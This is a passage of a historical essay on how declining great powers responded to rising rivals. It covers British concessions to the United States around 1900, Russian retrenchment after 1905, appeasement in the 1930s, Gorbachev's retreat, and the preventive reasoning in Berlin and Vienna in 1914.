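The third dispute was over the border between Alaska and Canada, which Britain and Russia had defined in a treaty of 1825 when their negotiators knew little about the mountains there. After the gold strikes of 1897, Canada claimed the heads of several inlets, which would have given the goldfields a Canadian port. In 1903 the two sides agreed to submit the question to six "impartial jurists", three from each side. President Theodore Roosevelt appointed his secretary of war and two senators, one of them his friend Henry Cabot Lodge, and let the British know he would not tolerate a deadlock.

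The British side consisted of two Canadians and the Lord Chief Justice of England, Lord Alverstone. Alverstone voted with the Americans on the inlets, and the Canadians refused to sign the award. Adams concludes that Lansdowne and Arthur Balfour, who had succeeded Salisbury as prime minister in 1902, appear to have persuaded Alverstone to compromise. Canada's prime minister, Wilfrid Laurier, believed that London had deliberately sacrificed Canadian interests. He was probably right about the motive, but the Canadian claim was also weak. Lansdowne privately thought the Americans had the better case on the inlets.

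*Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere* argues that the United States was so much stronger locally that Britain had to yield on the canal and Alaska. That seems too strong for the canal, since Britain turned down one treaty and the worst consequence was some rude letters between Americans. But refusing permanently would have been riskier. Salisbury told Queen Victoria that the Americans might abandon the 1850 treaty, and Britain would then have had to fight or accept the canal anyway. Britain could choose how and when to concede, but perhaps not much more.

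The British government also gave up little by making these concessions. Canada bore most of the loss from the Alaska award, and the Admiralty worried about the canal in case of a war that ministers did not expect.

### Leaving the Western Hemisphere

After settling the disputes, Britain removed the forces it might have needed to fight over them. In November 1903 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on strategy, decided to keep the garrisons at Bermuda, Jamaica and St Lucia strong enough to deter European warships but not to strengthen them against an American invasion. In July 1905 Canada took over the last two British garrisons on its soil, at Halifax and Esquimalt. The squadrons based at those ports also left.

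The army objected. Its former commander-in-chief, Lord Roberts, and the director of military operations put a secret note in the committee's minutes insisting that Britain should be able to hold Halifax against the United States. Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the navy in October 1904, disagreed. He expected the United States to win any war over Canada and said he would not spend "one man or one pound" defending it.

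Balfour never told the Canadians this. In April 1905 he affirmed that Canada had a right to the support of the whole empire's resources if it was in danger. Britain had therefore kept the commitment while removing most of the means to honour it, a form of retrenchment that works only if no one challenges the commitment.

In Haynes's terms, the successor in this region was the rising power, the United States. In December 1904 Roosevelt announced that the United States would police Latin American states that misbehaved or failed to pay their debts, partly to stop European governments from doing it. Britain had joined Germany in blockading Venezuela over unpaid debts two years before, but it welcomed the announcement because the United States would now collect debts owed to British investors without the Royal Navy's help.

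Britain had less success passing costs to its colonies. In 1902 a junior Admiralty minister suggested that Canada and Australia should each pay £300,000 a year towards the navy. At that year's colonial conference Canada offered nothing and Newfoundland offered £3,000. Canada saw no enemy except the United States, and it did not seriously expect the United States to attack.

### Japan, France, Russia and the fleet

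Outside the Americas, Britain looked for partners. Each of its three main agreements reduced the number of places where it might have to fight alone, but two also created new obligations.

| Agreement | What Britain gained | What Britain gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alliance with Japan, January 1902 | Help against Russia in East Asia | A promise to fight if a second power joined a war against Japan |
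| Entente with France, April 1904 | A free hand in Egypt | A free hand for France in Morocco, with diplomatic support |
| Convention with Russia, August 1907 | Russian restraint in Afghanistan and south-eastern Persia | A Russian sphere of influence in northern Persia |

The Japanese alliance nearly drew Britain into war with Russia. Japan went to war with Russia in February 1904, and that October the Russian Baltic fleet, on its way to the Pacific, fired on fishing boats from Hull in the North Sea, apparently taking them for Japanese torpedo boats. When Britain and Japan renewed their treaty in 1905, each promised to help if even a single power attacked the other's interests in East Asia or India. Britain thus gained help in defending its own interests but took on a larger obligation to Japan.

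The alliance still helped Britain. After Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in May 1905, Britain could bring its battleships home from China. Fisher had already begun redistributing the navy. McLay lists this as one of Fisher's four great reforms, alongside new rules for training officers, a reserve fleet with skeleton crews, and HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made older ones obsolete. Fisher recalled ships from distant stations, scrapped those too weak to fight and too slow to escape, and grouped the best in European waters. He wrote that "we cannot have everything or be strong everywhere", in a passage that The Federalist takes from MacDonald and Parent.

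Britain's naval budget fell from about £37 million in 1904–05 to about £31 million in 1907–08. This was retrenchment in the strict sense, but by 1913–14 Britain was spending about £49 million a year on its navy, mostly because of Germany.

### The South African War

In October 1899, a few days after the Venezuela award, Britain went to war with two small Boer republics in southern Africa, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. The Boers attacked first, as British reinforcements were arriving. But British ministers had pressed the dispute hard, partly because they feared that the Transvaal's gold would make it the dominant state in the region. The war lasted until May 1902 and cost more than £200 million. About 22,000 soldiers died on the British side, and tens of thousands of Boer and African civilians died in British camps. Britain annexed both republics.

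Britain made concessions to Washington from 1896 to 1901, but its foreign policy as a whole was becoming more expensive, which is hard to reconcile with steady retrenchment. In May 1901 Winston Churchill, then a new member of Parliament, complained that the army's ordinary budget had reached £30 million a year. In the speech, which the International Churchill Society reproduces, he set aside the cost of the Boer War because he thought economising during a war was the worst extravagance. The war cost about as much as seven years of the peacetime spending he thought excessive, and the overall cost of British foreign policy came down only after 1902.

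Britain's war in South Africa is better evidence that a state can accommodate a strong rival while attacking a weak one than it is of retrenchment. Such attacks would not show up in the rate of war between great powers. The war can be reconciled with retrenchment by arguing that Britain cut back where its interests were weak and fought where they were strong, since the Cape lay on the sea route to India. Ministers may have seen it that way, but retrenchment becomes very hard to refute if any war can be made to fit by calling its location vital.

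The Boer War also convinced the British that they were overstretched, more than any GDP figure did. Most of continental Europe sympathised with the Boers, and British troops lost battles to farmers. Zelikow counts the gloom that followed among the crises that economic data miss. American opinion also favoured the Boers, but President McKinley received their envoys politely and declined to press for mediation. This helped Britain and returned the favour of its friendly neutrality when the United States fought Spain in 1898.

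### What British officials wrote about decline

Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, told the colonial conference of 1902 that Britain was a weary Titan staggering under the burden of its fate, and asked the colonies for help. Friedberg (1988) took the title of *The Weary Titan* from that speech. He argues that Britain's rulers failed to understand and respond to the first signs that their industrial, financial, naval and military power was eroding. In his chapter on the navy, he calls the outcome the surrender of worldwide supremacy, though ministers did not describe it that way to the public.

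The letters that Adams quotes show that officials understood the naval part of the problem well. Britain's rule was to keep a navy as strong as the next two combined. In December 1900 Lord Selborne, who ran the Admiralty, told the chancellor that this meant matching France and Russia and ignoring the German, Japanese and American navies. In September 1901 he told Lansdowne that the standard would be impossible to keep if the United States used all its resources to build ships. The American navy then had about a ninth of Britain's tonnage. Selborne was responding to the strength he expected, as bargaining theory assumes leaders do, but he drew a peaceful conclusion.

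Others worried about money. Hansard (1902) reports a member of Parliament complaining that the cost of the navy had risen by 230 percent since 1885, while trade per head had risen by about 20 percent. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares a total with a figure per head. Britain's population had grown by about 15 percent, so total trade had risen by roughly 35 percent, but the navy's cost had still grown several times faster.

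Ministers did much less about the economy. In May 1903 Chamberlain began a campaign for tariffs that would favour trade within the empire, because he thought the empire would otherwise fall apart. By September he and several free traders had resigned from the government. The governing party lost the next election heavily. Reform at home was the only response to decline that split the government, whereas the concessions to Washington met little opposition in London.

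The Federalist quotes MacDonald and Parent as writing that British policy rested on "careful calculation of the balance of power". Friedberg describes much more confused officials. The diplomatic record falls somewhere between these accounts. Lansdowne consistently wanted good relations with the United States, but he approached each dispute separately, judging how strongly the Americans felt and deciding how much to concede. He had no plan for managing decline that covered the navy, the army, the economy and diplomacy together. A sensible overall result can come from separate departments trying to live within their means, which fits the argument that outside pressure matters more than strategic genius.

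The Federalist also credits this policy with prolonging the empire for another century. That overestimates how long it lasted, since India became independent in 1947 and most of the African colonies had followed by the late 1960s.

### Why the United States and not Germany

The simplest explanation is distance. The United States could bring far more force to bear in the Caribbean or on the Canadian border than Britain reasonably could, whereas the German fleet lay just across the North Sea from the British coast. If distance was the reason, Britain would have given way far from home and held firm near it, whatever kind of government it faced. This explains why a larger American navy worried the Admiralty less than a smaller German one. The Spectator (1909) added that the Americans had always been able to accept British command of the sea because Canada was a hostage against its misuse; Germany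 held nothing comparable.

Distance alone does not explain why Britain gave way to the United States. In 1861, during a quarrel with Washington, Britain sent more than 10,000 troops across the Atlantic to Canada, and it later fought in South Africa, about 6,000 miles from London. Distance mattered more by 1900 because the United States had grown so much.

A second explanation is that Britain needed to concentrate its forces against a nearer and more dangerous enemy. If so, Britain would have settled with lesser rivals once Germany became a serious threat, and moved its ships to face the German coast. The redistribution of the fleet fits this explanation, especially in its later stages, but the earlier concessions came too soon to fit. Salisbury gave way over Venezuela two years before Germany passed the first of its major naval laws. When the canal treaty was signed, the Admiralty was comparing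 its fleet with those of France and Russia. Selborne was alarmed by German hostility in April 1902, but Balfour replied that he found it "extremely difficult to believe" that Britain had much to fear from Germany.

The concentration argument works better in a looser form, in which Britain had too many possible enemies and settled with whichever ones it could. Germany was one of the candidates from 1898 to 1901. Chamberlain and others explored an alliance with Berlin, and the two countries made an agreement about the future of Portugal's African colonies. Concentration explains why Britain wanted a settlement, but not which country it would settle with.

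The third explanation is that the British and Americans trusted each other because they were alike. The political scientist Stephen Rock, in *Why Peace Breaks Out* (1989), argues that rivals are most likely to make peace when their strategic aims do not conflict, their economies complement each other and their societies have similar institutions and culture. Charles Kupchan, in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), describes a sequence in which a state with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them, that enemy responds with restraint, the two societies build ties, and people finally begin to describe the two countries as natural friends. He thinks this process goes furthest when both governments are used to legal limits on their power and the two countries have similar social orders and cultures.

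There is good evidence that Balfour believed in kinship with the United States. In January 1896, with the Venezuela crisis still unresolved, he said that the idea of war with the United States carried something of the "unnatural horror of a civil war", and he wrote much the same in private for years afterwards. Lansdowne spoke in public of "brothers across the ocean", but Adams found no such sentiment in his private letters and thinks he used it as a tool. Since the two men pursued the same policy, it evidently did not require a belief in kinship.

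Kinship was also a flexible idea. In November 1899 Chamberlain called for an alliance with both Germany and the United States, on the grounds that the three peoples belonged to related races. Within three years he was in a public row with the German chancellor, although the British and Germans were as alike as before.

Comparing only the United States and Germany cannot separate distance from similarity as explanations, because the United States was both farther from Britain and more like it. Adding the other three powers to the comparison helps a little.

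| Power | Distance | Liberal, elected government | British policy by 1907 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Far | Yes | Gave way |
| Japan | Far | Partly | Allied |
| France | Near | Yes | Settled |
| Russia | Far from Britain, near India | No | Settled |
| Germany | Near | Partly | Competed |

Distance doesn't explain Britain's agreement with France, and shared institutions don't explain its agreement with Russia and explain little about its alliance with Japan. Supporters of the identity explanation could fairly reply that these were different kinds of agreement. Britain made a contract with Japan and a truce with Russia and kept watching both, while it left its own territory in North America more or less undefended. Similarity seems to explain how far Britain trusted the United States better than it explains why Britain settled.

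Parham's distinction between vital and lesser interests probably explains more than any of these. The United States wanted a canal, a strip of coast and recognition as the leading power in its own region. Germany wanted a battle fleet that could challenge Britain in British home waters, and in talks from 1909 to 1912 it also sought a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war. Conceding either would have left Britain exposed to a state that already had the strongest army on the continent. Britain did accommodate Germany on colonial matters, and was still doing so in 1913 and 1914 over Portugal's colonies and the Baghdad railway.

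This explanation has its own weakness, because it relies on the United States not asking for more. In 1903 a congressman introduced a resolution to ask on what terms Britain would cede Canada, and the British embassy's military attaché wrote a secret report on how an American invasion would go. The resolution attracted little support, but if it had attracted more, Britain would have had very little military force left in North America to back up an objection.

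The settlements with France and Russia were less clear-cut than the one with the United States. Schools History's *Gordon (1974) on the ineffectuality of British Policy* quotes a historian who sees them as insurance against facing Germany without allies, but also as a dangerous half-way adjustment. Britain's commitments reduced its freedom to stay out of a war, but it never made the full alliance that might have restrained France or deterred Germany.

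## Concessions by Russia after 1905, Britain before 1939 and the Soviet Union after 1985

The 1907 Anglo-Russian convention eased Britain's position in Asia, but it helped Russia even more, because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and nearly lost control of its own cities. The Russian government made further concessions over the next few years. Britain and France made concessions to Germany in the 1930s, as the Soviet Union did to the United States in the 1980s. None of these states launched a preventive war against its main rival. Russia still ended up fighting in the First World War, and Britain and France in the Second, while the Soviet Union avoided such a war and then broke apart.

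### Russia after the defeat by Japan

In the peace treaty of September 1905, Russia gave up Port Arthur and its railway in southern Manchuria, ceded the southern half of Sakhalin and accepted Japan's dominance in Korea. The next month, strikes forced Tsar Nicholas II to promise an elected parliament with real powers, the Duma. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, adds that four years of poor harvests and tight budgets followed, and that peasant unrest tied down several infantry divisions in the interior. He writes that Germany and Austria-Hungary were unusually secure from 1904 to 1908.

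The Russian government settled the disputes it could. In July 1907 it agreed with Japan to divide Manchuria into spheres of influence, and a month later it signed the Anglo-Russian Convention. It also stayed close to France, whose investors had kept it solvent with a very large loan in 1906.

Some ministers wanted a bolder policy. Early in 1908 the foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, proposed acting with Britain against the Ottoman Empire. The prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, refused because he thought a mobilisation would bring back the revolution. The finance ministry wanted restraint in both diplomacy and military spending, but it lost the argument over spending. Gatrell (1994), in *The defence burden, 1907–1914*, explains that France wanted a strong Russian army to keep pressure on Germany, a new generation of naval officers wanted a modern fleet, and Nicholas sided with the officers.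 By 1910–12 Russia had committed to building powerful fleets in both the Baltic and the Black Sea. Russia therefore accommodated its rivals for most of this period, but held down its military costs for only a few years.

Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in October 1908, and in March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation. The Russian army was in no condition to fight, so the government gave way. Stevenson thinks this humiliation pushed Russian leaders towards rearmament. From 1909 they also had the money, because a run of good harvests calmed the countryside and filled the treasury. By 1914, according to Country Studies, Russian steel production equalled that of France and Austria-Hungary. Peace abroad helped the recovery, but so did the good harvests, and it is hard to say how much retrenchment contributed.

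Stevenson traces the military side of the recovery through four measures.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1910 | Army reorganisation | Units reach wartime strength faster, but peacetime garrisons move back from the Polish border |
| 1912 | New war plan | Russia invades Germany and Austria-Hungary at once instead of defending first |
| December 1913 | Railway agreement with France | Troops reach the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917–18 |
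| July 1914 | Final approval of the "Great Programme" | A larger army with more artillery by about 1917 |

Mental Floss' *The Arms Race Shifts into High Gear*, a popular history, puts Russia's peacetime army at 1.2 million men in 1913, with 1.45 million planned for 1914 and nearly 2 million for 1917, an increase of more than 60 percent in four years.

Russia's 1910 reorganisation was ambiguous. Russia moved troops away from its western border and adopted a defensive plan, which a friendly observer could have taken as reassurance, but it also sped up mobilisation. In Yoder's terms, it had combined a signal of restraint with a new capability. Berlin and Vienna concentrated on the faster mobilisation and planned against it.

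These years are the basis for Zelikow's warning that successful retrenchment can be more dangerous than decline. He quotes a historian's description of Russian ministers in July 1914 as showing "arrogance and anxiety in equal measure". Stevenson gives similar evidence. In the autumn of 1912 Russia kept an extra 350,000 conscripts in uniform to strengthen its hand in a Balkan crisis. In July 1914 the war and navy ministers backed a firm line and were even enthusiastic about the possibility of war.

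In *Russian Empire*, Sanborn (2014) finds much more anxiety than arrogance among Russia's leaders. The Great Programme was years from completion, and he sees no real evidence that the main decision-makers thought 1914 was a good time for a war. Notes from the Council of Ministers show that they worried most about keeping Russia's status as a great power. Several predicted that war might bring down the regime, but they thought it more dangerous to back down again. Sergei Witte, a former prime minister, and Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, were among those who urged the tsar not to fight Germany, according to Spartacus Educational's *Russia and the First World War*.

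These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Fear for Russia's status made ministers want to stand firm in both 1909 and 1914, but in 1909 they gave way because they knew the army could not fight. By 1914 the army had recovered, which explains why their decision changed. Conceding saved Russia resources, as in Treisman's model, but each earlier retreat probably also added to ministers' fear and made them less willing to concede again, an effect the model omits.

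By 1914 Russia had also recovered enough to refuse Austria-Hungary's terms but not enough to deter Germany, whose leaders feared the army Russia would have by 1917. The war destroyed the monarchy within three years.

### Britain and France facing Germany in the 1930s

By 1936 Germany was spending about 13 percent of its national income on its armed forces and Britain about 5 percent. British ministers worried most about aircraft, because they expected bombers to devastate London in the first weeks of a war.

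| Year | Aircraft built in Germany | Aircraft built in Britain | German aircraft per British one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1934 | 1,968 | 740 | 2.7 |
| 1936 | 5,112 | 1,877 | 2.7 |
| 1937 | 5,606 | 2,153 | 2.6 |
| 1938 | 5,235 | 2,827 | 1.9 |
| 1939 | 8,295 | 7,940 | 1.0 |

These totals include training aircraft and do not measure quality, but they show that British output lagged badly until 1937 and had almost caught up by 1939. British defence spending rose from about £108 million in 1933 to £186 million in 1936 and nearly £400 million in 1938.

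The best chance for an early war came on 7 March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of Germany bordering France that two treaties required him to keep demilitarised. The force had roughly 20,000 regular soldiers, and only three battalions crossed to the western bank of the Rhine. France had a legal right to drive them out, but its army had no plan for doing so without a large mobilisation, and an election was weeks away. The chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, estimated that Germany had close to 300,000 men in the area, a figure that included police and paramilitary formations. The British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the French foreign minister that he could not accept even one chance in a hundred of war.

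A French advance would probably have succeeded with modest losses, but it is less clear that it would have removed the German threat. Germany's aircraft factories would have stayed open, and unless the humiliation brought Hitler down, France would have had to be ready to march again a year or two later against a stronger army. Preventive war in 1936 looks attractive now mainly because we know how bad the later war was, whereas Baldwin and Gamelin were comparing it with a peace they thought might last.

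Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. The leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted towards Germany by the Rhineland crisis and that British rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade, so they used appeasement to delay the war until then. The older view, popularised by the 1940 polemic *Guilty Men* and later by Winston Churchill's memoirs, is that ministers misjudged Hitler and thought they could satisfy him. Ripsman and Levy's article drew objections, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continued the debate in the same journal, in *Correspondence*.

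Both views predict concessions and some rearmament up to 1938, so telling them apart requires looking at what ministers wrote in private and how they used the time they had gained.

Several documents support Ripsman and Levy. In February 1934 a committee of senior officials named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" and planned to repair Britain's defences over about five years, which would have made Britain ready in 1939. In March 1938 the chiefs of staff advised that Britain and its allies could not stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. On 20 September 1938, during the crisis that led to the Munich Agreement, General Hastings Ismay wrote that time was on Britain's side and that it would be better to fight in six to twelve months. Only about five of the Royal Air Force's 29 fighter squadrons then had modern Hurricanes.

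Ismay's note fits the buying-time thesis very well, but it came too late to have caused the decision to concede. Chamberlain had flown to see Hitler five days earlier and had already told him that he personally accepted the transfer of the Sudetenland. The note may still have reassured ministers about the decision.

Chamberlain's words fit the older view better. On 19 September 1938 he wrote to his sister that Hitler had given him the impression of "a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. A month after Munich he told the cabinet that people were putting false emphasis on rearmament, as though the agreement required Britain to enlarge its programmes, though he was willing to speed up the existing ones. On 10 March 1939, five days before German troops entered Prague, he told journalists that the outlook for peace was good.

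The army is the best evidence of how Britain used its time. A government that expected to fight Germany alongside France would need soldiers to send there, and training them takes years. The cabinet agreed to equip an army for the continent only in February 1939, and it introduced conscription that April, after Hitler had broken the Munich agreement. Air defence did get priority throughout, which is consistent with buying time, but a government that hoped for peace and wanted protection against bombing in case war came would have done the same.

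Ripsman and Levy are probably right about the military advisers and the early planning, but their thesis fits Chamberlain poorly in the six months after Munich. It seems to fit the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, better. In April 1938 he warned British ministers that Hitler's ambitions went beyond Napoleon's, but he signed the Munich agreement that September, after his air force chief had told him that Germany would destroy the French air force within weeks.

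Whatever the motive for delay, buying time makes the most sense for a state whose chance of winning is improving. In the earlier example, a state with a 40 percent chance of winning gets 3 by fighting at once. If three years of rearmament would raise its chance to 60 percent, waiting and then fighting is worth 3.6, even if the state concedes the whole pie in the meantime. But if its rival arms equally fast and the chance stays at 40 percent, the later war is worth only 2.2 today, and waiting is better only if the state keeps at least 30 percent of the pie each year until then.

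Britain's position in the air improved. By the summer of 1940 it had a chain of radar stations and several hundred modern fighters, most of them built since Munich. On land, the delay helped Germany at least as much. The allies lost about 35 Czechoslovak divisions and a fortified border, and Germany gained the Czech arms industry. When Germany attacked France in May 1940, three of its ten armoured divisions relied heavily on Czech-built tanks. France fell in six weeks, while Britain survived, protected by the sea and its stronger air force. The delay of about eighteen months therefore helped Britain a great deal but may have left France worse off.

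### The Soviet Union under Gorbachev

Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) gives the fullest account of how far the Soviet Union had declined by the time Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and halved between 1975 and 1980. Over the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Before 1914, Britain's growth lagged Germany's by only 0.8 points, which was enough to alarm British politicians.

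The Soviet economy's relative decline was slow. The CIA estimated that it peaked in 1970 at 57 percent of the size of the American economy, a figure that many economists consider too high. Ten years of growing one point more slowly than the United States would cut that to about 52 percent. The strain of competing from that position was more serious. The Soviet Union spent 15 to 20 percent of its GDP on defence, at least four times the American share. Its allies in Eastern Europe took subsidised energy and sent back goods that few others would buy. Soviet officers expected the next generation of weapons to depend on microelectronics, but in 1987 the Soviet Union built 51,000 personal computers while the United States built more than 8.6 million.

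Brooks and Wohlforth add that Western companies were by then sharing research and spreading production across many countries, which the Soviet Union could not do while it was isolated. They use this to explain why Moscow tried to open up to Western firms instead of taking even more from consumers, as Russian governments had usually done when the country fell behind.

Before he retrenched, Gorbachev raised planned military spending for 1986–90, tried to win the war in Afghanistan by escalating it, and agreed to send more arms to clients in the developing world. He expected faster growth to pay for this. The table sets Brooks and Wohlforth's economic figures beside his main foreign-policy decisions.

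| Year | Growth in output | Budget deficit, share of GDP | Main steps abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 4.1% | 2.4% | Leaders set a two-year target for leaving Afghanistan |
| 1987 | 1.3% | 6.2% | Treaty with the United States scraps intermediate-range missiles |
| 1988 | 2.1% | 8.8% | Withdrawal from Afghanistan begins; Gorbachev announces a cut of 500,000 troops |
| 1989 | 1.5% | 11% | Withdrawal ends in February; Moscow lets communist rule in Eastern Europe collapse |
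| 1990 | −12% | 14% | Moscow accepts a united Germany in NATO |
| 1991 | −13% | 20% | The Soviet Union dissolves |

The troop cut was large by any ordinary standard. Soviet leaders discussed publishing the true cost of defence to head off criticism of the cut, but Gorbachev refused, arguing that if people knew the real burden, they would think the cut absurdly small.

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic pressure explains most of the Soviet change of course. Other scholars give more weight to "new thinking", a set of ideas about common security and cooperation with the West that Gorbachev and his advisers adopted. Brooks and Wohlforth test their argument by looking at officials who rejected those ideas. If the ideas were the main cause, these hard-liners should have reacted very differently to the same economic facts.

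Many Soviet defence officials did not resist retrenchment. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, said in 1999 that the Soviet Union had to get out of the Cold War because it lacked the power to oppose NATO. Igor Belousov, who oversaw the arms industry, told colleagues that the economy was nearly broken and that they could accept a two-to-one disadvantage in an arms treaty. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for defence industry, did resist, claiming that the military took less than 12 percent of output. Gorbachev put the share at 20 percent, and Baklanov later conceded that it might have been 15.

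The Soviet Union was also under pressure to retrench before Gorbachev. His predecessors had capped the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 they privately ruled out invading Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* also reviews this early evidence. Wohlforth sees the same reluctance to take on the burden of using force in 1989, and argues that standard realist theory predicts appeasement as Moscow's best response to decline. This would be stronger support for the theory if realists had made the prediction in 1980, but the realist Gilpin wrote in 1981 that states facing decline had mostly fought.

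English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth leave out the influence of the new thinkers. They replied in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, where part of the dispute is whether the hard-liners had a real alternative. Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, doubts that even complete access to the archives would fully vindicate either realism or an approach based on ideology.

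The Soviet budget deficit almost quadrupled as a share of GDP between 1986 and 1988, before the troop cut, so economic pressure could well have prompted the cut. But output was still growing slowly in 1989, when Moscow gave up control of Eastern Europe, and did not collapse until 1990. The collapse helps explain why Gorbachev accepted German unification on Western terms, but it came too late to explain why he gave up control of Eastern Europe.

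Gorbachev also created part of the pressure himself. Brooks and Wohlforth describe how his attempt to speed up growth failed and produced deficits, debt and inflation. A more cautious leader would have faced the same slow decline in 1985 but perhaps not the fiscal crisis of 1988. The material explanation for the later concessions therefore depends partly on choices that the material conditions of 1985 did not require.

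Poland gives the best comparison because Moscow faced the same problem there twice. In 1981 Soviet leaders would not pay for an invasion, but they pressed the Polish government to crush Solidarity itself, and it did. In 1989 Solidarity won a partly free election, and Gorbachev encouraged the Polish communists to accept a Solidarity-led government. A local crackdown would again have cost Moscow far less than an invasion. Poverty can explain why the Soviet army did not invade in either year, but not why Moscow gave up the option of a local crackdown in 1989. Gorbachev's ideas seem to have mattered a great deal in that decision.

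The hard-liners' testimony is also weaker on this point than on arms control. Most of it concerns military spending, and a general could support having fewer tanks but still oppose losing East Germany. Brooks and Wohlforth say they explain the general turn to retrenchment, not each decision along the way. But particular decisions in 1989 and 1990 ended the Cold War, and Suri (2024) argues that most of the policymakers who took such steps did not fully understand where they would lead.

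The retreat soon reached the Soviet Union's own territory. Katz's *The Decline Of Soviet Power*, written before the Soviet Union dissolved, quotes Gorbachev's warning that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state". Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, a few months after neighbouring Poland left communist rule without Soviet intervention. In MacDonald and Parent's terms, Moscow's commitments were interdependent. Its refusal to use force in Warsaw or Prague made its threats less credible in Vilnius, where its troops killed 14 people in January 1991 and then stopped.

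Yazov, Baklanov and the head of the KGB had tolerated the retreat from Eastern Europe, but they attempted a coup in August 1991, just before the signing of a treaty that would have transferred much of the central government's power to the republics. The coup failed within three days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had split into fifteen states. Retrenchment abroad may have hastened the breakup, although a bankrupt government with restive republics could have lost control in other ways, some of them much bloodier.

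### Avoiding a preventive war and achieving security

A declining state that decides not to attack avoids only the wars it would have started itself. Counts of retrenchment are a poor guide to what happens next. MacDonald and Parent date Russia's decline to 1903, so a five-year window ends in 1908, after the settlements with Japan and Britain but well before the crisis that led to war. They date the Soviet decline to 1987, so the same window ends in 1992, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved and no great-power war had occurred.

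A recovering state also faces the commitment problem as a rising power. The bargaining models imply that Russia, once it began to regain its strength, needed to rise slowly or reassure Germany about what it would do later. Instead it adopted an offensive war plan and a railway programme with a known completion date. The railways were the part of Russia's recovery that Germany found most threatening. Russia could in principle have rebuilt its army without them, but France, which was financing much of the recovery, had made them a condition of new loans.

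British rearmament also created a deadline. In November 1937 Hitler told his military chiefs that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its lead in armaments would shrink after that. Slower rearmament would not have made Britain safer, however, since Hitler wanted land in the east whatever Britain did. A state in Russia's position has to worry about frightening a rival that might otherwise leave it alone, while for a state in Britain's position the main danger is wasting the time that concessions have gained. Both have to choose a policy before they know which kind of rival they face.

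Brooks and Wohlforth point out that nuclear weapons made retrenchment easier for the Soviet Union to accept, because no rival was likely to invade however many divisions it disbanded. Tsarist Russia in 1905 and Britain in 1938 had no comparable protection. But nuclear weapons could not close a budget deficit or stop Lithuania from declaring independence, and the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of them when it dissolved.

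## Declining powers that fought or considered it

Leaders of Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914 and of Japan in 1941 expected their countries to be much weaker within a few years, and all three countries went to war. Unlike the Soviet Union in its last years, they had no nuclear weapons to protect them while they declined.

Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, finds preventive arguments behind most of the wars he surveys. He thinks perhaps ten of them might not have started if leaders had not seen, or imagined, a closing "window", a period in which a state is about to lose relative strength. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Like Gilpin, Van Evera and Taylor start from wars that occurred, so they miss the governments that feared decline but stayed at peace.

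### Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914

German generals had been asking for preventive war for decades. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, the elder Helmuth von Moltke asked Bismarck for one in 1875 and 1887, and Alfred von Schlieffen asked again in 1905. Political leaders refused each time, and Schlieffen probably lost his job because of his request.

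By 1914 German generals had a more specific deadline, because Russia was due to complete its army programme and Polish railways in about 1917. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened the whole plan. France had also lengthened military service in 1913.

The younger Moltke, the elder Moltke's nephew and now chief of staff, told the foreign secretary in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance of winning. On 1 June he said, "We are ready, and the sooner it comes, the better for us." His deputy, Georg von Waldersee, had written in May that nobody seemed likely to attack Germany soon, but that its prospects of a quick victory were still very good. Waldersee's reasoning was preventive rather than preemptive, since he did not expect an imminent attack.

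The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, is harder to classify. On 4 June he told the Bavarian ambassador that he rejected a preventive strike because it would bring down several monarchies. A month later, after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne, he promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary did to Serbia.

In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (2012) uses the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant, to explain the change. Bethmann feared that Germany's position would become untenable once the Polish railways were finished, and that Austria-Hungary would desert Germany if Germany didn't help it. He hoped for a quick Austrian victory over Serbia that might split Russia from France. He would accept a war with both, which the generals expected to win, but he thought a war that included Britain too dangerous. In 1918 he said that "in a certain sense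 it was a preventive war". Some historians suspect that Riezler later rewrote his entries for July 1914, so their exact wording is less reliable than their general meaning.

Austria-Hungary feared Serbia, which had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 and appealed to many South Slavs under Austrian or Hungarian rule. The Austrian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, urged war against Serbia about twenty-five times in 1913 alone. In 1914 he said that war would have been a safe bet in 1908–09 and a fair one in 1912–13, but was now a gamble that the monarchy had to take. Decline cannot explain all of his enthusiasm for war, since he had also wanted to fight when he thought the odds were good.

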